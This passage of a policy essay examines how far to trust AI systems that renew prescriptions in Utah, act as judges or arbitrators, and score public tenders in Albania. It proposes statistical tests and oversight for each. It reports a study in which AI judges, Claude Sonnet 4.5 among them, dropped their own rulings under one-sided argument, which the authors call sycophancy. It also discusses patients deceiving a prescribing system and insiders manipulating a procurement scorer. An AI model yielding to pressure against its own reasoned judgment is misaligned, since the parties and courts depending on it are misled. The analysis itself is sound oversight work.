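All of these limits assume that future patients will resemble those in the test. Early users of a new app may be healthier or more comfortable with technology than later ones. Doctronic also reports that many people return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If 250 prescriptions come from 120 people, they provide much less evidence than 250 independent cases would, because a patient who misunderstands a question once may misunderstand it each time.

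Some patients will also give false answers to get a drug they want. An outside team that tried to trick Doctronic's system found potential vulnerabilities. The state considers harm to typical users unlikely, and excluding controlled substances removes much of the motive for lying. Even so, a record without errors among honest patients is poor evidence of how the system handles dishonest ones.

The limits also hold only if reviewers notice every mistake. If they notice only half, 500 cases with no reported errors show an error rate below 1.2 percent, not 0.6 percent. A doctor who has approved 200 sensible renewals in a row may well read the next one less carefully. The state could measure the share of mistakes doctors catch by secretly adding some wrong renewals to the files they review, and stopping them before they reach a pharmacy. If doctors caught 40 of 50, the state would raise the limit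 by about a quarter.

Some mistakes won't show up in any file, because the harm appears weeks later in a clinic or hospital. Doctronic has to report only the harm it becomes aware of. In October 2026 the state signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test AI tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). These large health systems can more easily find out what happened to patients, because they treat many of those who become ill.

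Evidence also accumulates more slowly once doctors review only a sample of renewals. If they review 10 percent, the AI has to issue 300,000 renewals before doctors have reviewed 30,000. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic's second stage will use a 10 percent sample, although the original agreement required doctors to review every renewal in that stage.

### When the model changes

A track record is evidence about the version of the system that produced it. Under its agreement, Doctronic is expected to keep improving its AI by training it on clinical outcomes and updating its guidelines. The agreement doesn't require a new round of doctors' approvals after a change. If the company released a new version every 100 patients, even a perfect record would put the upper limit on each version's error rate no lower than 3 percent.

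Even a small adjustment to the system can change its error rate. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases in which it was too cautious. Suppose the system had been approving 720 of every 1,000 requests, 22 of them wrongly. After the adjustment, it approves another 100, 30 of them wrongly, because tuning can't perfectly separate needless caution from justified caution. The error rate among its approvals rises from 3 to more than 6 percent, although 70 more patients get the medicine they need without waiting.

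The state could evaluate each update without discarding the system's earlier record. It should require the company to record which version decided each case. The company would then run the new version on old files and have doctors review every decision that changed. If the new version changed none of 10,000 decisions, the same 3/n rule would put the rate of changed decisions in similar cases below 0.03 percent, so most of the old record would still be useful. If it changed 200, doctors could tell whether the update helped by reviewing only those 200, though they would not find mistakes that both versions make.

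Old files can't fully test a system that interviews patients, because a new version might ask a patient different questions and get different answers. The company should therefore also test it on invented patients, including cases that trigger each hard stop, and then have doctors approve its first real prescriptions again. The number of prescriptions doctors check should depend on the size of the change and the danger of the drug. A company that replaces the whole model should repeat the first stage. Correcting a spelling mistake in a message to patients shouldn't require any of this.

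Changes that only send more cases to doctors could take effect at once, since they add delay but no unsupervised approvals. Changes that let the AI approve more cases should wait for the tests. The company should also keep the old version ready, as the European weather centre does with its physics-based model.

Caputo's "material-model-change trigger" would be a legal rule for deciding when a model update needs a new procedure. Utah's slides for the medical board list oversight throughout a model's life, including checks for performance drift, as one of several possible approaches to long-term regulation.

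### The doctors' objections

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after it took effect, and they objected to renewals without a proper assessment of the patient. The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every renewal and that the state could change or cancel the pilot. This was a good answer for the first stage, but the board's concern also applied to later stages, when no doctor would approve renewals beforehand.

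In response to the complaint about consultation, the state now discusses new proposals with a working group from the board and plans to have outside evaluators examine them too.

The American College of Physicians objected in June that agreement between the AI and its reviewers does not by itself establish that the AI is safe to use alone. It also argued that a refill request can be a chance to discover that a patient is getting worse. For example, a pharmacist pointed out in Drug Topics (2026) that a pharmacist, unlike the AI, can measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril.

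Doctronic replies that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the woman's usual doctor might not measure her blood pressure either, and the AI would at least ask her about side effects. The agreement also limits how many times she can renew a drug before she has to see a clinician. The reply is fairly strong if her own doctor would have renewed the drug without seeing her, but weaker if the AI replaces an appointment or if her doctor knows something from her medical record that she doesn't mention. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether to require access to that record, and the state's slides list better use of health records among the improvements to the pilot.

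Supporters also argue that many people would otherwise get no timely care. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county, according to Doctronic's proposal. Doctronic's AI is available at any hour and renews a prescription for $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, while a video visit with one of the company's doctors costs $39. Matt Pavelle, the company's other co-founder, attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to people not taking their medicines. He attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, but that 30 percent includes people who can't afford the drug, whom a faster renewal wouldn't help much.

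In spring 2026 the state acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The most useful evidence would probably be whether patients spend fewer days without their medicine, which the state could measure by offering the service to a random half of applicants. It should also test the simpler remedy of having doctors write prescriptions that last a year. Doctronic's own proposal cites an American Medical Association article on how doctors can save two hours a day this way. For patients in stable condition, year-long prescriptions might remove most of the renewals that the AI is meant to handle.

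## AI judges and arbitrators

Utah lets AI systems prescribe with less checking as their records grow. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), law professor Volokh proposed a similar path for AI judges, before any program could write a convincing legal brief. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, surveys suggest that most US federal judges now use AI in some way. One appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. These judges still make the decisions themselves, while Volokh asks what a program would have to show before it could make them alone.

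### Volokh's test for an AI judge

Volokh starts from the premise that people should evaluate a program by its output rather than its method. If a system diagnoses illnesses reliably, doctors should use it whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. He would apply the same test to judging, provided the program gives written reasons for its rulings.

Volokh answers some critics' objection that a machine cannot truly follow rules by comparing two hypothetical programs. One applies legal rules its developers have written into it, and the other generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against precedents. He would prefer the second if expert readers found its opinions more faithful to the law, even though it doesn't follow rules in any familiar sense.

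He calls his method for comparing programs with people the Modified John Henry Test, after a railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. It has three steps:

1. The program and about ten average performers, such as ordinary trial judges, complete the same ten or so tasks.
2. A panel of about ten experts, perhaps retired judges, evaluates the work without knowing which of it came from the program.
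3. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average person.

Volokh uses the average judge as the standard because a court that adopted the program would be replacing average judges, not the best ones. The right average depends on the job, so he would compare a candidate for the Supreme Court with experienced appeal judges.

The panel judges opinions by how persuasive they are. Experts disagree about which rulings are fair, wise or correct, and often think more than one answer is defensible, but each can say whether an opinion convinced them that its result was right. Volokh's AI judge would therefore write the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible outcome and issue the one it estimated was most likely to persuade. Questions of fact, such as whether a witness lied, have true answers, so he proposes testing the AI's answers to them on cases where the testers know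 the truth, perhaps from evidence that emerged later.

A program that passes could move from drafting to deciding, a step Volokh calls the "AI Promotion". It would begin by writing opinions for a judge to edit, then recommend outcomes, and finally decide cases once judges almost never needed to change its work. He compares this to a law firm that checks every brief a junior lawyer writes until it makes her a partner. He also thinks leaving a judge in charge has a drawback, because the judge may favour a lawyer who donated to his election campaign. American constitutions would probably need amending first, and Volokh's main practical worry is that people would hack the program or exploit its glitches.

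Ten cases are too few to justify the promotion. Suppose the panel would accept 90 percent of an average judge's opinions but only 80 percent of the program's. The program would still have a 38 percent chance of getting at least nine of its ten opinions accepted. A court would need hundreds of cases to detect that difference reliably.

### Persuasive opinions and correct ones

Volokh argues that if a judge's opinions keep persuading you, it makes little sense to call her bad at judging. But an opinion that leaves out an awkward document, or describes a precedent a little too favourably, may persuade a reader who would have rejected it after studying the whole file. Retired judges, as Volokh notes, have decades of practice in resisting manipulation. However, they got that practice in courtrooms where an opposing lawyer could point out what was missing.

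The panel should therefore see the full file, and the test should include a control. The program could write an opinion for each outcome in every case, with each evaluator reading only one of them. Suppose the evaluators accept 90 percent of the opinions for the outcome the program chose. If they also accept 85 percent of the opinions for the opposite outcome, their approval mostly reflects the program's skill at writing opinions. An acceptance rate of only 20 percent for the opposite outcome would be much better evidence that the program decides cases well.

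### How easily arguments sway AI judges

A judge must listen to arguments without simply siding with the better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how well AI models do this. They took 15 appeals that had divided the human judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments. Twenty AI judges, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, then decided cases after reading the facts and one argument for each side.

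Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random, so a judge that ignored the quality of the advocacy would have sided with each advocate about half the time. None of the AI judges did. Across all pairings, the stronger advocate typically won 58 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the judge. The researchers also reran some cases with the parties and their arguments in reverse order.

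| AI judge | Stronger advocate's wins in the most unequal pairing | Decisions that changed when the order was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro for the order test) | 67% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% |

GPT-5 nano could hardly tell a strong argument from a weak one, which is the only reason it looks the least persuadable in the middle column. Its decisions changed more than half the time when the order changed, so it was close to guessing. After reading an argument for only one side, it abandoned its original decision in 82 percent of trials, compared with 7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

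Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11 percent of trials when it read only the opposing argument, but in 55 percent when the conversation also included its own earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained to be helpful to agree with the user. A court using such a model should not let only one party respond to a draft ruling.

Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* reported the research as a serious warning about miscarriages of justice. But the experiment had no human judges, so it lacked the baseline needed to tell whether the models were too persuadable. Human judges also respond to good lawyers, which is partly why people pay for them. Suttle and Lillis also chose appeals that had divided judges, where advocacy was likely to matter more than it does in ordinary cases.

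Some evidence suggests that the models responded to the wrong things. Two law graduates compared pairs of arguments, and both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the AI judges did. But the AI judges found GPT-4o the least persuasive, while neither graduate ranked it last. The graduates are not a firm standard either, because they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, barely more than the 90 expected by chance. Such disagreement is also a problem for Volokh's test, which relies on a panel's sense of what is persuasive.

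The effect of order is easier to condemn, since no legal principle makes a party's argument stronger because the court read it first. A court could run every case in both orders and send it to a human judge if the result changed. With GPT-5.1, about one in six of these hard cases would have gone to a human judge.

It is harder to protect a party whose opponent has a better advocate. Volokh's design might help a little, because the program would itself look for the best case for each side. When Suttle and Lillis gave a model acting as an advocate a summary of the lawyers' arguments from the real case, it beat the same model without the summary in all eight comparisons, but usually by a small margin. So missing arguments seem to explain only part of the difference between a strong advocate and a weak one.

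### A war-crimes appeal and a car accident

Law professor Eric Posner and researcher Shivam Saran used two experiments that other researchers had already run with American federal judges. In each experiment, one answer was supposed to be legally correct, so Posner and Saran didn't have to judge persuasiveness.

In *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), GPT-4o decided an appeal based on a real case from the war in the former Yugoslavia. A court had convicted an army chief of aiding war crimes by supporting the forces that committed them. The issue was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had directed his help specifically towards the crimes. In half of the runs, the precedent did not require this proof, which supported the conviction. In the other half, a different precedent required it, which supported reversal. The defendant was either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation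 or an unrepentant one who ridiculed the tribunal.

GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows how often it upheld the conviction when precedent supported doing so, alongside the results for 91 law students and 31 judges who decided the same appeal.

| | Sympathetic defendant | Unsympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 96% |
| Law students | 91% | 92% |
| Federal judges | 40% | 100% |

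The defendant's character had a large effect on the judges but almost none on GPT-4o or the students. Across all four versions, precedent had no reliable effect on the judges.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Only about eight judges decided each version, and the precedent did not bind them. A judge might also treat a defendant's remorse as evidence of what he intended. GPT-4o had to work from summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent, because the judgments averaged 164,000 words, more than it could read at once. Its 100 decisions are also more like 100 answers from one person than the votes of 100 judges. The working-paper version of *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) reports that the researchers tried to prompt GPT-4o to decide more like the human judges, but failed.

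The later study, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), uses a much more ordinary case. A passenger is severely injured in a car accident, and a court values her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. She would receive the full amount under Nebraska law, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 when the human judges took part in 2017 and 2018. The judge only has to choose which state's law applies.

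The experiment compares a rule with a standard. In some versions the court sits in Wyoming, where the rule is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In others it sits in South Dakota, where the standard is to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the accident and the people involved. The experiment's designers took this to be the state where both people lived, which was never where the accident happened.

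GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 of its decisions, and Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent. The 61 judges followed it 52 percent of the time, or 61 percent if each version of the case counts equally. Sympathy for one party or the other had no reliable effect on the models or the judges. The judges' results make more sense when grouped by what the law required:

| Judges who followed the law | Law required the cap | Law required full damages |
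|---|---|---|
| Wyoming's rule | 67% | 88% |
| South Dakota's standard | 26% | 64% |

The judges seem to have disliked the cap, and to have avoided it more often when a vague standard gave them room to.

Less capable models did worse. One of them, GPT-4.1, was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case, apparently because it always chose the state where the two people lived. A court that tested it only on South Dakota cases would have given it a perfect score. A good test therefore has to vary the law as well as the facts, to see whether the program's answer changes with the law.

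### Measuring accuracy in real cases

In real cases, unlike in experiments, nobody fixes the right answer in advance. In *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, Hasday (2025) suggests ways to show that an AI judge is more accurate than human judges. He thinks this would make a much stronger case for using AI judges than showing that they are cheaper and accurate enough.

One way to assess an AI judge is to test how often it agrees with appeal judges. Suppose appeal judges upheld 85 of 100 trial rulings. A program given the same files as the trial judges would have to agree with the appeal judges in more than 85 cases to beat the trial judges. This test is practical, but it probably overstates the trial judges' accuracy, because appeal courts often uphold rulings they would not have made. It also covers only cases that someone appealed, and the program's training data may have included the outcomes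 of published cases.

Another is to build a program that reproduces what a majority of qualified judges would decide. The argument for this relies on the Condorcet jury theorem. If each of n judges is right with probability p and they make their mistakes independently, the probability that a majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where n is odd, the sum covers every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from n. If each judge is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 65 percent of the time and a majority of eleven 75 percent.

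The theorem works in reverse when most judges make the same mistake. In one version of the car accident case, where South Dakota's standard required the cap and the injured passenger was sympathetic, only about 18 percent of the judges followed the law as the designers understood it. A majority of eleven such judges would be right less than 1 percent of the time. A program that copied the majority would therefore make a common bias nearly universal, unless the judges were right and the designers had misread the law.

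### Whether stricter judging is better judging

Baseball has faced a version of this question. Human umpires wrongly call about 8 percent of balls and strikes, Hasday reports, and even critics of the automated system that the top minor league was using by 2025 accept that it is more accurate. But umpires don't apply the rulebook literally. When a pitch only clips the bottom of the strike zone's front edge, they usually call it a ball, as players and fans expect, although the written rule arguably makes it a strike. Because a machine can apply the rule exactly, the league has to decide whether it wants the rule as written or as umpires have applied it.

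Posner and Saran doubt that all of the judges' departures from the law in the car accident case were errors. South Dakota's standard lets a court weigh several connections. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all happened there, and called the shared home in Nebraska trivial by comparison. That is a reasonable reading of the standard, so GPT-5's perfect score in South Dakota partly measures agreement with the experiment's designers. Wyoming's rule leaves much less room for differing interpretations. The judges followed it about 77 percent of the time, and GPT-5 always did.

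Legal realists, who hold that judges also base decisions on policy and justice, might defend the Wyoming judges too. The cap would cost a badly injured woman $500,000. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps, including Kansas's in 2019. In his University of Chicago lecture, Posner noted that law students apply the law as rigidly as AI does, and asked whether anyone would want students as judges.

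But a court that strikes down a cap does so openly and gives reasons that the legislature can answer. In the experiment, most of the opinions didn't mention the effect of the cap. If a judge chooses Nebraska law to avoid the cap and writes only about where the parties lived, the driver who has to pay cannot contest the real reason. Following a legislature's clear decisions is part of the competence it should want from anyone who decides on its behalf. Strict application also makes it easier to see that a law is unjust, because the legislature can't rely on judges to soften it quietly.

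Consistency can be a drawback when the law deliberately leaves a choice open. A model that reads South Dakota's standard the same way every time turns it into a rule that the state chose not to have. If every court used that model, appeal courts would see no conflicting decisions to alert them that the question deserved another look. Posner also wants people to make the close calls: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Consistency is more valuable in routine cases, where the question has a clear answer and a litigant gains nothing from judges arguing about it.

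### An AI arbitrator for construction disputes

Volokh recommends starting with arbitration, in which the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. Many businesses would accept an AI arbitrator to save time and money, and the public could see how it performed before any court required people to use one. For consumer disputes, he suggests that a consumer group and a business group agree on a set of test cases and the results they would accept. This is a better test than judging how persuasive the AI's opinions are, because a well-written opinion couldn't change the results the groups had already agreed on.

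On November 3, 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit organisation that has handled more than eight million cases since 1926, made an AI arbitrator available for construction disputes. AAA-ICDR (2025) describes the process:

1. Both parties choose to use it. Otherwise the case goes to ordinary arbitration.
2. The dispute has only two parties, and they argue it entirely through documents.
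3. The parties check whether the AI has understood their submissions.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the outcome, revises it if necessary and authorises the final award.

The association trained the system on its past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. A person still approves every award, so in Volokh's terms the system has not yet been promoted.

The design avoids some known weaknesses. With no live witnesses, the AI doesn't have to judge who is lying from how they behave. The parties can correct a misunderstanding before it affects the award, instead of waiting for an appeal. At that stage there is also no ruling yet for them to argue against, which is sensible given how easily Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned its own decisions. But the parties check only whether the AI has understood their arguments, and a system can summarise an argument accurately and still give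 it too little weight.

The association plans to extend the service to other industries and larger claims, but the announcement gives no error rate and no comparison with human arbitrators. Before expanding, the association should publish how often arbitrators change the AI's proposed outcomes. A low figure could mean that the outcomes are good or that the arbitrators approve them too readily. To find out which, the association could have a second arbitrator decide a sample of files without seeing the AI's work. If the second arbitrators agree with the AI much less often than those who review its proposals, the proposals are influencing the reviewers.

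### What consent changes

Two building firms that choose an AI arbitrator consent to its authority over their dispute, which answers Estlund's question about what gives an expert authority over others. A tenant whose landlord sues him in state court has not consented, so the court would need a statute allowing it to use an AI judge.

Firms can also stop using an arbitrator that decides badly, while a tenant can't take his case to another state's courts. An arbitrator's mistake mostly harms the parties who took the risk, but a court's ruling can set a precedent that affects people who had no part in the case.

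Consent to arbitration partly makes up for a weak right of appeal. American courts rarely overturn an award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong, and firms accept this in return for a quick result. A court that imposed an AI judge on people would have less excuse for limiting appeals. It should let the losing party ask a human judge to reconsider both the facts and the law.

A state court could also require both sides to consent before an AI rules on their case. This would be a reasonable start, but the choice has to be real. If a human judge is available in two years and the AI in a week, a tenant who needs his deposit back to rent another flat will probably choose the AI whatever he thinks of it. Consent also means little in arbitration if a large contractor writes the AI arbitrator into every contract and small subcontractors have to sign to get work.

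An AI system's success in arbitration would be limited evidence that it would work in court. The firms that opt in probably have disputes that can be decided on documents, and most can afford someone to present their case well. Many tenants have no lawyer and would face a landlord who has one. Since the AI judges in Suttle and Lillis's experiment favoured stronger advocates, a system that works well between two firms could do much worse in a housing court. The court would have to test the system on its own cases, including ones that one side argues badly.

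People may also regard a machine's ruling as unfair even if it is correct. In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2023), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than those before a human one. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and when its decision was easier to understand. The gap seemed to come more from doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than from a belief that only a human could treat people with respect.

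If that is right, good evidence of accuracy might make AI judges more acceptable, and so might offering a hearing, which the construction service doesn't do. But people could find a hearing reassuring even if it had no effect on the ruling. A court could check whether hearings affect rulings by having the AI decide a sample of cases from the documents alone and again after the hearing. For example, if a tenant explains at the hearing that the landlord's photographs show a different flat, the second ruling should reflect that.

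## Albania's AI minister for public procurement

Unlike Utah and Amsterdam, which ran limited trials before deciding how far to trust their systems, Albania announced the delegation first. On September 11, 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented a new cabinet that included Diella, an AI system he put in charge of public procurement, the buying of goods, services and building work from private companies. Rama promised that tenders, in which companies bid for these contracts, would be "100 percent free from corruption" and said Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

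Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's online portal, where it helped people obtain official documents. As minister, it was supposed to assess every bid independently and objectively, according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). It was also supposed to take over tender decisions from the ministries gradually. The president's decree made Rama responsible for Diella, so a human politician is accountable for its actions.

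### What Diella has decided so far

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of Diella awarding a contract. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, February 2026) described Diella as still a chatbot. An IT expert told Shehu there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker.

In March, Rama said the government was putting the whole procurement process "into the hands of artificial intelligence", with very little human involvement. But he also said the relevant committees would always make the final decision, according to Telegrafi's *Albania, the first in the region to modernize public procurement*. In May, *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026), a paper for the European Movement Albania, reported that the government's technology agency was expected to buy a different AI system for tenders. If it does, Diella's record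 on the portal would be almost no evidence of how the tender system will perform.

The timetable has also been unclear. In September, economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj said the goal was to bring AI into procurement in autumn 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. On October 7, she said its use would begin "within the autumn", according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026). She may have meant a smaller tool, because on November 17 Rama said Albania was only now ready to start building its new electronic procurement system.

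Rama presented a model in which one central body buys for the ministries. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* reports that Diella "is being prepared" to help with technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids, and that humans will still make the decisions. Kokonozi's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reports that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will soon join Diella.

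The plan has therefore shrunk from full automation to decision support. This is sensible for an untested system, but it weakens the original argument, because a company can still bribe the committee if the committee makes the final decision. An AI score might make bribery harder if the committee has to publish the score and explain any decision that departs from it.

### The investigation of the agency behind Diella

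The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella with Microsoft. On December 16, 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors announced an operation against what they say is a criminal group that rigged the agency's tenders. A court placed AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). Prosecutors were investigating 12 tenders, mainly for server maintenance, according to Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Place AKSHI Director Under House Arrest*.

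Prosecutors also allege, in a statement quoted in Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI*, that the group forced rival companies to drop their complaints about tenders, which could have changed who won. According to a later report by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, prosecutors suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarises the OCCRP's findings, adds that prosecutors accuse senior officials of taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets linked to the alleged scheme.

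By August 2026, the two officials and two technology company owners faced charges, but prosecutors had not indicted them and the investigation was continuing. Balkanweb reports that Rama has defended the agency and said there was a rush to arrest its former director. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. Karaj explains in *How “Diella” Was Used by the Russian Pravda Network to Spread Disinformation* (2026) that a widely shared story about Diella being arrested for taking a bribe in bitcoin was satire, which a Russian disinformation network spread as news.

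Even if a court cleared everyone, the plan would require bidders to trust the people who can change Diella's instructions, with no way to check what those people do. According to the journalist Anliker, AKSHI runs Diella, the portal and the state's databases, and it reports directly to Rama.

### A claim about motive

Rama argues that officials award contracts to the wrong companies because they want money, fear threats or owe someone a favour. In his view, software would award contracts properly because it has no use for money and no family to threaten.

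The part about motive is mostly right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A lottery machine can't take a bribe either, but nobody would use one to choose who builds a hospital. An AI system could misread a bank guarantee, or prefer the company that writes the most polished bid, much as AI judges favoured the stronger advocate in Suttle and Lillis's experiment. Immunity to bribes doesn't prevent these failures of competence.

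The argument is closer to the case for independent central banks than to the case for experts. A government may want clean tenders in general and still want an exception when a friend's company bids for a motorway, so procurement meets Tucker's condition that the government has trouble committing itself to the goal. Giving the decision to a decision-maker with no such ties would solve this problem only if the government could not change its instructions later. This is a good reason to put an AI procurement system beyond ministers' reach. Albania has instead made the prime minister responsible for it and left it with an agency that answers to him.

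### Where discretion remains in a small tender

Suppose a town wants a company to maintain its school buses for a year, and three companies bid. The system gives each bid a quality score out of 100 and a price score of

100 × lowest price / bidder's price

It then combines the two using weights that the town has chosen. The last three columns show the total scores under different rules.

| Company | Price | Quality | Price 70%, quality 30% | Price 40%, quality 60% | Price 70%, quality 30%, without A |
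|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €80,000 | 60 | 88 | 76 | – |
| B | €100,000 | 90 | 83 | 86 | 90 |
| C | €90,000 | 70 | 83 | 78 | 91 |

A wins under the first set of weights and B under the second. C wins if the town keeps the first set but requires experience that A lacks, such as three earlier contracts with Albanian towns. The system does the arithmetic correctly each time. An official who wants C to win can add that requirement to the tender documents without influencing the scoring. The requirement might also be a reasonable precaution against an inexperienced company, and nobody could tell from the scores why it was added.

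C would also win if someone threatened A's owner into withdrawing. Prosecutors allege that the group at AKSHI put this kind of pressure on companies that had complained. An evaluator who can't be bribed wouldn't prevent this, because the threat is aimed at the bidder.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as quality. If the system reads each company's maintenance plan, its instructions determine whether a large workshop is worth more than a fast response to breakdowns. An insider could change those instructions or, less conspicuously, give C a copy of the system and let it revise its plan until the quality score rose from 70 to 86, just enough to beat A under the first set of weights. Rama has promised that Diella will be auditable and traceable at every step, but a log of the tender would record only an excellent bid from C.

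The town still has discretion after it awards the contract. It could accept C's bid of €90,000 and later agree to pay €30,000 for extra work that nobody else had a chance to bid for. Software could flag the increase, but someone who knows about buses would have to judge whether the work was necessary.

Diella's planned role in writing specifications might reduce some of this discretion. A system that had processed thousands of tenders could flag that towns rarely demand three earlier contracts for a job this small. But officials would still have to specify what the town needs.

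### The case against the current officials

The strongest argument for the plan is that procurement run by people is corrupt. Brojka cites figures showing that Albania has prosecuted 30 former high officials in corruption cases and convicted 10. International IDEA (2025) reports that prosecutors have also accused Belinda Balluku, who was deputy prime minister at the time, of manipulating procurement for a €190 million tunnel project. A procurement expert Brojka interviewed thinks that AI could limit outside influence on evaluations and replace vague grades such as "sufficient" with numbers. If many contracts now go to companies because of their personal connections, even a mediocre AI system might choose better.

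The baseline looks much healthier in the government's own figures. In his November speech, Rama said the share of procedures without prior notice, in which officials negotiate directly with a company, had fallen from 31 percent in 2012 to 2.4 percent last year. He also said 23 percent of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid in 2025, compared with 32.3 percent in the European Union. If these figures mean that tenders are clean, there is less reason to replace the people who run them.

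However, they are weak evidence of that. A rigged tender can attract several bids if some are fake, which would make the single-bid figure look better. Prosecutors in the AKSHI case accuse three businessmen of issuing false invoices or competing only for show. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how often Albanian tenders go to the wrong company, which is the baseline the plan needs.

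Replacing many officials with one system also concentrates the risk of corruption. Suppose 100 committees each award one tender, and companies bribe 10 of them. If there is a 5 percent chance that someone secretly controls the system that replaces the committees, the expected number of rigged tenders falls from 10 to at most 5. But a person who controlled the system could choose the winner of all 100. They would probably rig only the few largest, because that would bring in most of the money and be harder to notice than rigging them all.

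Another option is to use AI to check the committees without replacing them. Brojka describes Alice, a Brazilian system that looks for fraud in tenders, and a Spanish early-warning system for tenders that may be corrupt. A company would then have to both corrupt the committee and get past the checker. This seems a better first use of AI in Albania because it requires much less trust in the software. The warnings should go to prosecutors or auditors as well as to the agency that ran the tender.

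### Evidence that would support the plan

No track record can establish that tenders are 100 percent free of corruption. By the arithmetic used for Utah's prescriptions, 3,000 tenders without a corrupt award would put the corruption rate below 0.1 percent, but only if auditors noticed every case, and people who rig tenders try hard to hide it. The promise also makes honest testing awkward, because a government that has promised perfection will not want to publish a test in which its AI minister chose the wrong company one time in ten.

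The government could start by having the system score several hundred past tenders with the companies' names removed. Independent evaluators, perhaps from abroad, should score the same bids, because agreement with the original awards would be a poor standard. Brojka warns that a system trained on corrupt tenders will go on favouring the same companies, and such a system would agree closely with the original awards. If the evaluators agreed with the original committees in 300 of 400 tenders and with the system in 360, that would be good evidence that the system applies the criteria better than the committees did. The test wouldn't show which company would have done the best work, because nobody can observe how the losing bidders would have performed.

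The sample should include tenders that a court has found to be rigged. If the rigging was in the specification, a system that follows the specification will choose the same winner, so the testers should also ask it to identify requirements that exclude companies for no good reason.

To test whether insiders can manipulate the system, the government could give outside testers the same access as AKSHI's staff and ask them to make a chosen company win without auditors noticing. If the testers made 20 attempts and the auditors caught them all, the auditors could still be missing up to 14 percent of attempts like these. Real insiders would also have more time and more to gain than the testers.

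The system could then score new tenders alongside the committees, which should record their own scores before seeing its results. Before each tender opens, the government should publish the weights and the system's instructions, and give auditors outside AKSHI a copy of the exact version it will use. Publishing the instructions would help all companies tailor their bids to the system, but if the instructions were secret, a corrupt insider could sell them to one company. The town could limit this tailoring by scoring things it can check later, such as how quickly a mechanic arrives.

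The law, as amended in 2024, allows AI to help draft tender documents, support electronic auctions, pause and resume tenders after complaints, and monitor contracts. Brojka's list of these uses does not include choosing the winner. Brojka also reports that the amendments don't specify how anyone will monitor the system or which institution is liable for its errors, and that AKSHI had not replied to questions about this by May 2026.

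A losing bidder should be able to see the scores and the reasons for them, and have people outside AKSHI re-examine the bids before the town signs a contract. Once the winner has spent six months repairing the buses, a successful complaint can bring compensation, but it is too late to rerun the competition. The right to complain also doesn't help a company that is afraid to use it, so if the owner of company A files a serious complaint and suddenly withdraws it, the reviewers should still finish their examination, and software should not restart the tender automatically.

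## Laws on when a machine may decide

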